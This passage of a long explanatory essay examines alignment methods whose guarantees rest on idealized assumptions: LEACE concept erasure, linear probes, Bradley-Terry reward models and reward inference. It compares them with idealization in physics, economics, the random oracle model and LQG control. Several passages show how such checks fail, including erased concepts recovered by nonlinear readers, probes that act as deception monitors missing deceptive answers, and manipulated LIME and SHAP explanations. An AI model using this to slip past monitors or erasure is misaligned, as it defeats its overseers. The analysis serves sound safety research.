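# Justifying AI alignment methods by ideal conditions they do not meet

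## What does it mean to rest an alignment method on conditions it does not meet?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Many alignment methods come with a mathematical proof that they work under certain conditions, but the researchers who publish the proof often add that real systems do not meet those conditions. Such a method has an idealized guarantee, which is a property proved from assumptions that the method's users know to be false of the real system. Some methods for reading a network's internal states, editing those states and learning what people want have guarantees of this kind. The value of a guarantee depends on how far the real system departs from the assumptions and how much worse the method works as a result, and the proof usually doesn't show either.

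One example is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method for removing information about a concept from a neural network's activations. These are the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. They carry information about the input, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman, and a developer may want the network to make its decision without that information. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues derived a formula that changes the activations as little as possible. They proved that afterwards no linear reader can predict the erased concept better than a constant guess does, under any convex loss. A linear reader bases its guess on a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two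 penalties. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

The network that receives the edited activations is nonlinear, so it may use information that a linear reader misses. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two activations, each either +1 or −1, have the same sign. If both activations average zero whether or not the concept is present, a linear reader cannot predict the concept from their weighted sum, but a reader that multiplies them detects it every time. *LEACE* acknowledges this gap. Its argument that a network cannot use a concept that no reader in some class can predict holds only if the class is expressive enough relative to the network. Belrose and colleagues nonetheless erased concepts at every layer of language models with up to 30 billion parameters, relying on evidence that networks store many features in linear form.

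In at least one nonlinear network, the erased concept could be read again one attention layer later. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used LEACE to remove the spatial extent of galaxies from the output of a model's first block. A linear reader of the averaged activations there explained 90.3% of the variation in extent between galaxies before the edit and none after it. At the later layer, a freshly trained linear reader explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. The edit still reduced how well the model's final activations predicted redshift, a proxy for a galaxy's distance, by about five times as much as a control edit with shuffled labels.

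### What follows when a condition is false

According to the LEACE theorem, a linear reader cannot detect the concept. Linearity is a sufficient condition for this result, so the theorem alone does not establish whether a nonlinear network can detect the concept.

Deep networks are a well-known example of a machine learning method that succeeds without a theoretical guarantee. A central theorem of statistical learning theory guarantees that a classifier's error on its training data will be close to its error on new data if the learning algorithm chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions. Deep networks do not meet this condition, since they are flexible enough to fit images with randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, yet when trained on real labels they predict new cases well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that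 this does not contradict the theorem. The guarantee requires a limited class because it has to hold for every possible distribution of data, but a method without the guarantee can still do well on the distributions it is used on.

When the assumptions behind erasure fail, the method can keep most of its protection or lose most of it, and one experiment showed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased attributes of faces from the activations of four image models and then trained new readers to recover them. They scored each reader by the chance that it ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, where the averages that LEACE equalizes are only roughly equal, linear readers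 scored between 0.538 and 0.554. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Protection fell slightly when the averages were not exactly equal and mostly disappeared when the reader was not linear, and neither amount could have been derived from the theorem.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses LEACE to remove grammatical information from translation and semantic parsing models, and concludes that in this case the effect of nonlinearly encoded features "should be negligible". Part of the evidence is how the models performed after all the labelled grammatical information was removed, which is relevant. The other part is that a linear reader failed to recover the erased labels. That result can confirm that LEACE removed the linearly encoded information, but the reader would also have failed if the network had kept the information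 in nonlinear form.

### Stability bounds

A stronger kind of theorem, called a stability bound, would give some assurance. It has the form "if A fails by at most ε, then B fails by at most f(ε)", where f(ε) goes to zero as ε does. Here ε limits how far the real system is from satisfying the assumption A, under a stated measure of distance, and f(ε) limits the resulting loss of the guaranteed property B. If f(ε) = 3ε and A fails by 0.02, then B fails by at most 0.06.

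Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a deduction from an exact premise to an exact conclusion is of no use to a physicist until someone also proves that the conclusion stays approximately right when the premise is only approximately true. His example of a deduction that fails this test came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who calculated the paths of a particle sliding without friction over a surface like a bull's head with infinitely long horns and ears. Arbitrarily small changes in the particle's starting position and velocity can decide whether it stays in a bounded region forever or shoots off along a horn. Better measurement does not help, because no bound on the error in the answer shrinks to zero as the measurement error does. *The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher, 2020) extends Duhem's requirement to the general rule that an inference from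 a property of a model to a property of the world is justified only if all sufficiently similar models have the property too.

LEACE has a simple stability bound for nearly linear predictors. It uses the logistic loss, the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions, which changes by at most ε when an output shifts by ε. After LEACE is applied, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, so a predictor whose output always stays within ε of a linear one's can improve on that guess by at most ε. If the concept is present half the time, the constant guess has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, and a predictor within 0.01 of linear can get no lower than 0.683. Once ε reaches 0.7, the bound rules nothing out, because the loss cannot fall below zero.

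Even this small bound applies only to the loss, not to the ranking. If a nonlinear reader ranks photographs very well, it will rank them exactly as well after all its outputs are multiplied by 0.001. But the outputs will then be almost constant, so the reader will count as nearly linear, and its loss will be hardly better than that of a constant guess. Anyone who relies on a stability bound therefore has to check that it limits the harm they care about.

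Some work outside alignment starts from bounds of roughly this form. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) surveys algorithms that use a machine-learned prediction about their input. Their designers aim for near-optimal performance when the prediction is good and ordinary worst-case performance when it is badly wrong. They also analyse how performance depends on the prediction's accuracy.

A stability bound also needs a value for ε that comes from the real system. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, criticizes researchers who assume a limit on an AI system's optimization power because the limit makes a proof possible. The post calls this "not an argument, just a wish". The same criticism applies to choosing a value for ε because it makes f(ε) acceptable.

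### Four methods and their main assumptions

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, to find out which information is present at which layer, and later as safety monitors that flag high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the network has already computed. Their main assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis applies to all concepts and the weak form only to some.

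*Concept erasure* is meant to make a concept undetectable in a model's activations. The developer fits an edit to examples labelled for the concept, then applies it to all later activations. The main assumption is that whatever reads the edited activations is linear.

*Reward models.* A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible responses to each prompt. A reward is a number that scores an action or a response, with higher numbers for better ones. Since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score responses accordingly. The training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

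P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If people do choose in this way, and all from the same reward, then enough comparisons reveal the differences between rewards. A group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not fit the formula under any choice of r.

In *reward inference from behaviour*, an algorithm infers the reward a person was pursuing from a record of what they did, instead of asking people to compare responses. Many rewards are compatible with the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs a model of how people turn a reward into actions. It may assume that they always take the best action available, or that they take better actions more often, according to a set formula. The method mainly assumes that this model is right. If a driver misses an exit through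 inattention, an algorithm that assumes perfect choice will infer that the driver prefers the longer route.

Developers then train a policy to earn a high reward. When the reward comes from a preference model, they commonly add a penalty for moving far from the policy they started with, and they measure the distance by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

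KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier P makes the outcome than Q does. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and the order matters. If a policy used to give two replies a probability of 50% each and training has shifted them to 90% and 10%, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37, and that of the old from the new is 0.51. The same quantity can express the size of a violation, for instance the gap between how people choose and how the Bradley-Terry model assumes they choose.

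### Assurance, design and explanation

People use idealized guarantees for different purposes. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, lists three goals for the mathematical analysis of algorithms: to predict or explain performance, to rank competing algorithms, and to inspire new ones. He advises anyone who proves or interprets a result to be clear about which goal it serves. The useful division for alignment methods is slightly different, since a guarantee can be used to assure people that a deployed system is safe, to guide the design of a method, or to explain why a method works.

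A guarantee has to meet the strictest standard when it is used for assurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines assurance as determining whether a system performs as expected, so the evidence has to concern the system in question. A theorem can provide that evidence if its conditions hold for the system, or if a stability bound exists and someone has measured how far the system violates the conditions. Otherwise, the assurance has to come entirely from testing. Testing for safety is also hard, because the claim concerns what a system cannot be made to do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore treats the 0.1% of cases that a system failed as more informative than a score of 99.9%. Based on their face experiment, He and colleagues recommend that practitioners "treat linear guarantees as linear" and add other protections,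 such as restrictions on access, where nonlinear readers are a threat.

The same question applies to the premises of more ambitious proofs. The *Guaranteed Safe AI* proposal combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantees are conditional on the chosen specification and world model.

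An ideal condition used only to guide design has to meet a much lower standard. It only needs to lead to a better method than the alternatives, and a comparison can settle that. To erase parts of speech from one layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the activations, while an older method called INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information linearly readable. That is a reason to prefer LEACE for this job whether or not the rest of the network is linear. Roughgarden makes a similar point about worst-case analysis, which judges an algorithm by its performance on the hardest possible input. It is a very poor guide to how well the simplex method for linear programming works in practice, since the method takes exponential time on contrived problems but routinely solves real ones with millions of variables. Yet the pursuit of worst-case guarantees has led researchers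 to thousands of new algorithms, many useful in practice. *Distributional Analysis* (2020) adds that even an input distribution nobody takes literally can lead to ideas that are useful much more widely.

An explanation needs a premise that is true, or close enough to true, and that affects the outcome. The classical theorem assumes a limited class of functions. Deep networks do not meet that condition, so the theorem cannot explain their success. Sterkenburg and colleagues find a related fault in newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that a network learns. They know of no theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to success on new data, so these accounts use the familiar word "simplicity" without the proof they need.

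For erasure, the missing premise would be that a network uses the concept in linear form, which an experiment can test. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error on text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. The model evidently relied on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the experiment doesn't show how much it also used nonlinear encodings of them.

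## When can a false assumption support a true conclusion?

Scientists often reason from assumptions they know to be false, and their conclusions are only sometimes reliable. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, yet it works well at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts it with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit. Both assumptions are false, and philosophers of science disagree about what makes one acceptable and the other not.

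### Adding the complications back

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that a simplification is justified if the results still hold as scientists gradually restore what they left out. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treated the nucleus as fixed and the electron as a particle in a definite orbit, and ignored relativity. The model still gave the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, correctly to three figures. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's had missed, and it reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take this as evidence that Bohr's main results did not depend on leaving relativity out.

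The same episode also shows that correcting one false assumption successfully does not show whether the remaining ones are harmless. Sommerfeld corrected for relativity and reached the right formula for the energy levels, but his model kept the definite orbits, which do not exist, and left out electron spin, which he knew nothing about. Physicists still use his formula, but they now derive it from quantum mechanics, with spin included.

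Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists usually cannot put the complications back one at a time. One reason is that factors too small to matter individually may matter together. If a modeller neglects fifty factors, and each would raise the result by 0.2%, the combined error is about 10%. Another is that the parts of a model depend on each other mathematically, so changing one may make the model stop working. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, likewise criticizes the common view that a model's accurate and inaccurate parts contribute separately.

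Some false assumptions also have no obvious correction. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an economic agent with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Giving this agent some uncertainty would not be enough to make it realistic, because Knight thought that people face some uncertainties to which nobody can attach probabilities. He later remarked that the perfectly informed agent was in effect a slot machine, with no intelligence at all. A realistic version would therefore need a theory of how people reason. Anyone who infers a person's reward from their behaviour has the same problem. To correct the assumption that people choose perfectly, they need to specify which mistakes people make and how often.

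### Leaving the false assumption in place

Angela Potochnik doubts that scientists need to remove their idealizations. In *Idealization and the Limits of Science* (2014), she calls idealizations in science "rampant and unchecked" and considers this good practice. She thinks science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that a false assumption can help people understand something by leaving out what they are not studying.

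Biologists, for example, often assume that a population is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is from one generation to the next. Suppose that 10% of a population carries a variant and that each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen parent. In a population of 10, the variant disappears within one generation with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In a population of 1,000, this practically never happens. Potochnik argues in *The Diverse Aims of Science* that a biologist who studies natural selection may have good reason to assume an infinite population even when the real one is fairly small, because she is not trying to learn about drift. She could not make that assumption if she were studying drift.

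In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's book on the subject, Currie replies that scientists may be seeking truth even when they use false assumptions. No biologist believes that a population is infinite, but many may well believe that selection tends to spread useful traits. That claim can be true of the causal pattern even if no single population fits it perfectly.

For alignment, Potochnik's own condition about purpose matters more than this dispute. When a guarantee is meant to give assurance, the neglected factor is often what people need to know about. A developer who erases gender from a network's activations wants to know whether the network can still use it, so the developer cannot ignore nonlinear information the way the biologist ignores drift. A researcher can ignore that information if the only aim is to learn how much the network relies on linearly encoded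 gender.

### Checks that stop short of a full description

Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but still think that idealizations need checking. They argue that the critics have attacked an unreasonable demand. It would require scientists to return from the model to a full description of the world, which nobody has. In their view, it is enough to show that the idealized model is close to a more realistic one, which may also be idealized, in the respects that matter for the purpose. They describe three ways to show this, with examples from physics. Each has a counterpart in alignment.

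*A check within a model* treats the false assumption as one setting of a parameter and asks what happens at more realistic settings. The ideal gas law says that PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. The van der Waals equation adds two parameters:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

In the van der Waals equation, a represents the attraction between particles and b the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within 0.5% of each other. In a 0.25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. Comparing the two shows where the ideal gas law is safe to use.

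The Bradley-Terry model of preferences can be checked in the same way. Suppose that a person who compares two responses chooses at random in a fraction λ of cases, through inattention, and otherwise follows the model. If the true difference in reward is d, the chance that they prefer the better response is

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^−d) + λ/2.

Setting λ to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose instead that λ is 0.02, and a developer unaware of the inattention fits the Bradley-Terry model to a very large number of comparisons of the same two responses. The fitted model estimates a true difference of 1 as 0.98, a difference of 3 as 2.82 and a difference of 8 as only 4.56. It still ranks the two responses correctly, and its estimates of small differences are nearly right, but its estimates of large differences are far too small.

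In *a check between models*, researchers test whether a result also appears in a model built on different and more realistic assumptions. The earliest mathematical models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without symmetry. Their theorems used a somewhat different definition of a singularity and assumed the existence of certain surfaces from which light cannot escape. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such surfaces can form under general conditions. The result held at each step, although no single step gave a full description.

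Concept erasure has failed a check of this kind. Small neural networks model whatever might use the activations more realistically than linear readers do, and in the face experiment by He and colleagues they could still detect the erased attributes. Unlike the singularities, undetectability depended on the simplifying assumption, which was that readers are linear.

The check can also compare models of different systems. Physicists have argued that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. Luo and Chua stress that the two systems must also behave alike physically, since similar equations are not enough to support this conclusion. An argument that applies a result about one kind of neural network to another needs similar evidence that the two behave alike.

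In a *check by measurement*, scientists repeatedly refine a model and compare its predictions with observations. When astronomers first applied Newton's law of gravity to the slow turning of the Moon's orbit, they obtained only about half the observed rate. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further, and the extra terms accounted for the rest. A single success could be luck, so the model is supported when the gap between prediction and observation shrinks over many refinements and in many settings. By contrast, physicists gave up the Bohr-Sommerfeld theory partly because its predictions kept disagreeing with new experiments, however they adjusted it.

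Suppose a linear probe misses 5% of a language model's deceptive answers in short conversations and 30% in long ones. The difference suggests that something about length causes the extra errors, perhaps the way the probe combines activations from many words. The developers can change how it combines them and measure again, including on other topics and models. If the gap keeps shrinking, they have some reason to rely on the probe in similar settings. If the gap remains after every refinement, they have reason to doubt that the network represents deception linearly.

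Luo and Chua acknowledge that some readers may find their account too permissive, and one of their examples supports that worry. The Ising model is a grid of two-state units that physicists use to describe magnets, and also gases near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. In 1964 it gave 5.20 for a number that describes how pressure varies with volume near that point. Experiments suggested about 4.2, and older models gave 3. Luo and Chua count this in the Ising model's favour because it came closer than the older models, and later refinements did narrow the gap with experiment. But the Ising model's error was 1.0 and the older models' error was 1.2, and such a small improvement over the alternatives would not show that an AI system is safe.

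Alignment researchers also often lack a well-tested theory for judging which model is more realistic, whereas physicists usually have one. Small neural networks are more realistic readers than linear readers, but nobody knows how closely they resemble the later layers of a large network. Measurements support a model only in settings similar to the ones measured. Knuuttila and Morgan note that field experiments on poverty relief, which usually rest on an idealized model of behaviour, may succeed at one site and do less well at another.

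### When the limit is misleading

A check within a model can also go wrong mathematically. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) explains how by distinguishing two things that people often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization, in his sense, is a different system, often a fictitious one, whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone that has just begun to fall through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the stone's release. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization, and its speed is exactly gt. A physicist can use either one here, but in other cases the choice matters.

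In one example, Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into an ellipsoid that extends a distance a on either side of its centre. At a distance x from the centre along the long axis, the cross-section is a circle of radius √(1 − x²/a²). For any fixed x, this radius approaches 1 as a grows, so the ellipsoid's limit is an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1.

Now compare surface area with volume. The volume of the ellipsoid is 4πa/3, and for large a its surface area is very nearly π²a. The ratio of area to volume therefore approaches

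π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.356.

A length L of the cylinder has a curved surface area of 2πL and a volume of πL, so its ratio of surface area to volume is exactly 2. The ellipsoid's ratio starts at 3 and falls to 2.367 when a is 10 and 2.356 when a is 100, but it stays above 2.35 for every ellipsoid in the sequence, even though the ellipsoids approach the cylinder. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not help.

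This happens because an ellipsoid always tapers. When a is 1,000, the radius 10 units from the centre is 0.99995, almost the same as the cylinder's, but halfway to the tip it is 0.87, whatever the value of a. Stretching moves the taper farther from the centre but does not remove it. Suppose the sphere is stretched into a capsule instead, which is a cylinder with a rounded cap at each end. The caps stay the same size while the middle grows, so the ratio does approach 2. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good approximation of a long capsule but not of a long ellipsoid.

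The limit can differ from the systems that approach it in more basic ways. Norton considers a row of identical weights, each joined to its neighbours by springs, with every weight at rest and no spring stretched. A finite row stays at rest forever, but he shows that the equations for an infinite row also allow it to start moving by itself, which violates the conservation of energy. He gives two neighbouring weights a motion that begins extremely gently, then works out how the next weight must move to cause it, then the one after that, and so on. This fails in a finite row because the last weight has nothing beyond it to push it, but an infinite row has no last weight.

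A small departure from an assumption can therefore lead to a large departure from the conclusion. Whether it does depends partly on what "small" means, since a long ellipsoid is close to the cylinder at any fixed distance from the centre but not over its whole length. The Bradley-Terry example has the same structure. For any given pair of responses, the error disappears as the rate of inattention λ goes to zero. But the inferred difference can never exceed ln((2 − λ)/λ), which is 4.6 when λ is 0.02 and 6.9 when it is 0.002, so at any nonzero λ the error grows without limit as the true difference grows. A stability bound can cover every pair only if the true differences have a limit. If none exceeds 5, the error is at most 0.92 when λ is 0.02 and 0.14 when it is 0.002.

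Norton concludes that when an infinite system behaves differently from the finite ones, scientists should rely on the finite ones. However, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues report in *Infinite Idealizations in Science* Michael Strevens's argument that a model with a truly infinite population explains evolution better than the finite model it comes from. Strevens may be right about explanation, but a safety claim is about the system that people will actually use, so Norton's advice is sound for safety claims.

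### Judging assumptions by their predictions

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He was defending the assumption that firms maximize expected returns against studies that found they do not. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, considers the essay confused but finds a better argument in it. Friedman also wrote that a theory picks out the forces important for some class of phenomena. On that reading, someone who makes a false assumption also claims that whatever it leaves out has a negligible effect, and that claim can be true.

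Mäki separates this claim from three others that people may have in mind when they state a false assumption. For erasure, a researcher who assumes a linear reader may mean that nonlinear information has a negligible effect, that the result applies only to readers that are linear or nearly so, or that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable or will be relaxed later. The researcher has a reason to expect protection in practice if the effect is negligible or the readers are nearly linear, but not just because the mathematics is manageable or the assumption will be relaxed later.

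Successful predictions are good evidence about cases like those already observed, but they are not enough to tell which new cases are similar. Galileo's law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum, yet it predicts the fall of a stone very well. Someone who knew only that the law had worked for a thousand stones could not tell that it would fail for a parachute. They could tell if they had also examined the vacuum assumption and knew how air affects falling objects.

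The cases missing from an AI system's tests may be the dangerous ones. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. That figure holds only if the uses resemble the tests. If the system would do harm only with powers that no tester has given it, no number of tests without those powers would reveal the problem. Developers also cannot wait for a prediction of safety to fail, because the failure might be the disaster they want to prevent. They have to ask which assumption would fail in the new situation and what would happen as a result.

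### Idealizations that mislead

In explainable AI, agreement between predictions can hide what matters. The field's methods try to show why a complex model made a decision. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature of a case contributed. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the case. If a bank's model refuses a loan, LIME might identify the applicant's high debt as the main reason.

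The linear model is false as a description of the complex one, and Sullivan asks whether it is false in the way the ideal gas law is or in the way the nitrogen model was. She adopts Strevens's idea that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. One possible test is whether the simple model gives the same outputs as the complex one. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. But even perfect agreement would not show that both models produce their outputs for the same reasons. A stricter test is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the complex model's decision stays the same. If a lender's model uses ethnicity but the explanation mentions only debt, this test could reveal the omission.

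Sullivan knows of no experiment that has applied the stricter test directly. But she cites work in which researchers manipulated LIME and SHAP so that the explanations hid the most important feature, and she concludes that the methods do not reliably meet the standard. Her conclusion depends on what the explanations are for, since a developer looking for bugs may be satisfied with an explanation that is probably right, while a rejected applicant wants to know the actual reason.

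Whether an idealization misleads also depends on its audience. The ideal gas law rarely misleads physicists, because they know where it departs from the truth. Loan applicants usually do not know this about an explanation from LIME, so even a technically good idealization can deceive them. Erasure carries a similar risk, because a customer may hear only that the developer has erased a concept, when a researcher has proved only that no linear reader can detect it.

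## How have proofs with false premises fared in cryptography, control engineering and economics?

Alignment guarantees that assume ideal conditions are too new to have much of a track record. Cryptographers, control engineers and economists have relied on such guarantees for decades, and in each field someone eventually proved that a standard guarantee could fail badly when a premise was false.

### Hash functions that stand in for random ones

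A hash function is a short public program that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The outputs look random, and many digital signature schemes depend on them. Proving anything about a scheme that contains a real hash function is hard, so *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) proposed doing the proof with an ideal one, called a random oracle. The oracle is a truly random function, and everyone, including an attacker, can learn an output only by asking for it. Once the proof is done, the designer replaces the oracle with a real hash function.

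The random oracle model is false, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to be nearly true. Anyone who has a real hash function's program can run it and compare the outputs, so if closeness is measured by how well an observer can tell the function from a random one, every real hash function is as far from random as it could be. Bellare and Rogaway warned that a proof in the model does not guarantee the security of the real scheme. Many cryptographers still believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that an attacker would have to find a weakness in the particular hash function.

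In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved this belief wrong. They modified a secure signature scheme so that, before signing a message, the signer checks whether the message is a program that, when given its own text as input, returns the same string as the oracle does for that text. If it is, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle and 256-bit outputs, each message an attacker tries passes this check with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so 2⁸⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit the hash function's own program as the message. The two strings then always match, and the attacker gets the key.

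Choosing the hash function at random from a large family does not help, because the scheme's users need to know which function was chosen, and then the attacker knows too. Checking for a match might require the signer to run a very slow program, so in the final version of the scheme the attacker attaches a short proof that the match occurs, which the signer can check quickly.

Such a trap can be added to practically any scheme while leaving its proof in the model intact, though no designer would add one by accident, and Canetti and colleagues call their own schemes "unnatural". The three authors drew different conclusions and printed them separately. Canetti thought the model a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich was willing to use it as a sanity check that exposes some bad designs, but denied that passing the check is evidence of security. Halevi much preferred standards built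 on schemes with such proofs, since the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks.

Practitioners kept using the random oracle model, which had given them simple, fast schemes that resisted all known attacks. The alternatives were not obviously safer. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, found no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a weakness in the real protocol. They also gave several examples of protocols that were redesigned to avoid random oracles and gained weaknesses the originals lacked.

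### The 2025 attack

One of the random oracle model's main uses is to justify the Fiat-Shamir transformation. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a computation has a certain result, and the verifier catches false claims by sending random challenges. The transformation removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything exchanged so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later. Some blockchain networks rely on such proofs. Arnon and Yogev (2025) write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that nearly all systems that produce short proofs of this kind depend on the assumption that security in the random oracle model carries over to the real hash function.

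In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the assumption fails for a class of systems built on the GKR protocol, some of which are in use. These systems can prove statements about any program, including one that computes the hash function. An attacker can therefore write a program that computes the verifier's challenge and adjusts its own output so that a false claim passes.

Arnon and Yogev illustrate this with a toy protocol. The prover claims that some secret input makes a program C output the string y, and commits to that input. The verifier then picks a random string ρ and accepts if C outputs either y or a 0 followed by ρ. The second option is harmless while the verifier picks ρ, because nobody can write C to match a string that does not exist yet. After the transformation, ρ is a hash of the commitment and the public data. An attacker can then write C to compute this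 hash and output a 0 followed by the result, and claim that C can output a string of all ones. The verifier accepts this claim even though it is false, since C's output always starts with a 0.

The GKR protocol has no such option, but a false claim has a tiny chance of surviving its random challenges. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) bounds this chance for proofs that someone has updated a large data structure correctly. For a circuit with 2²⁰ outputs and 100 layers that each read 2²⁰ values, the bound is less than one in 10³³. A computer has checked part of the argument. But the bound applies only to the interactive protocol, whose challenges are random, and the 2025 attack works by making them predictable.

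Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), expects no practical attacks and considers the new cases only slightly less contrived than the old ones. Arnon and Yogev call the result "particularly alarming" because it threatens systems in use. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, for attackers who control the program's code. The danger depends largely on who writes the program, so a company that proves results only about its own fixed, published program is much less exposed than a service that accepts programs from strangers.

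The attack also led to repairs. In the systems Fenzi studied, software first converts the program into a mathematical statement. He proved that computing the first challenge from that statement, instead of from the program, blocks the attack. Arnon and Yogev traced the general problem to a step in the usual security proof, which fixes the protocol before introducing the oracle, so the program cannot consult the oracle. They changed the model to allow this, and the known type of attack then succeeds inside the model, so a proof can address it. They proved that the transformation resists this type of attack if it is modified to make the prover first solve a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the program takes to run. They acknowledge that an attacker might still exploit the structure of a real hash function in some other way.

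The random oracle model remains in use. *VRMaaS* (2026), a proposal for making the scores of a rented reward model verifiable, relies on it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes proofs in the model as strong evidence but not a guarantee. That description seems right unless the attacker can place the hash function inside the statement to be proved, in which case it seems too generous.

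### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

A controller reads measurements from a machine and sends it commands, as an autopilot does when it moves an aircraft's rudder. Around 1960 engineers began to compute optimal controllers by minimizing the average of a sum of squared errors and squared commands. They assumed that the machine's state, such as its position and speed, changes linearly in response to the commands, and that both the motion and the measurements contain Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The resulting LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the noisy measurements, and computes its commands as if the estimate were exact. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, attributes the method's popularity partly to its automatic design procedure, and mentions its use in aircraft and the space programme, where good models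 were often available.

Even a good model is slightly wrong. A rudder might turn an aircraft 10% more sharply than the model predicts. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, without a filter, a theorem guarantees a generous tolerance for this kind of error. The system remains stable if the effect of its commands is the predicted effect multiplied by any constant above one half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed when the filter is included.

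Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let m be the actual effect of a command divided by its predicted effect, so that m is 1 when the model is right. Let q be the weight that the designer gives to errors relative to commands, and σ the strength of the disturbances. The system is unstable whenever
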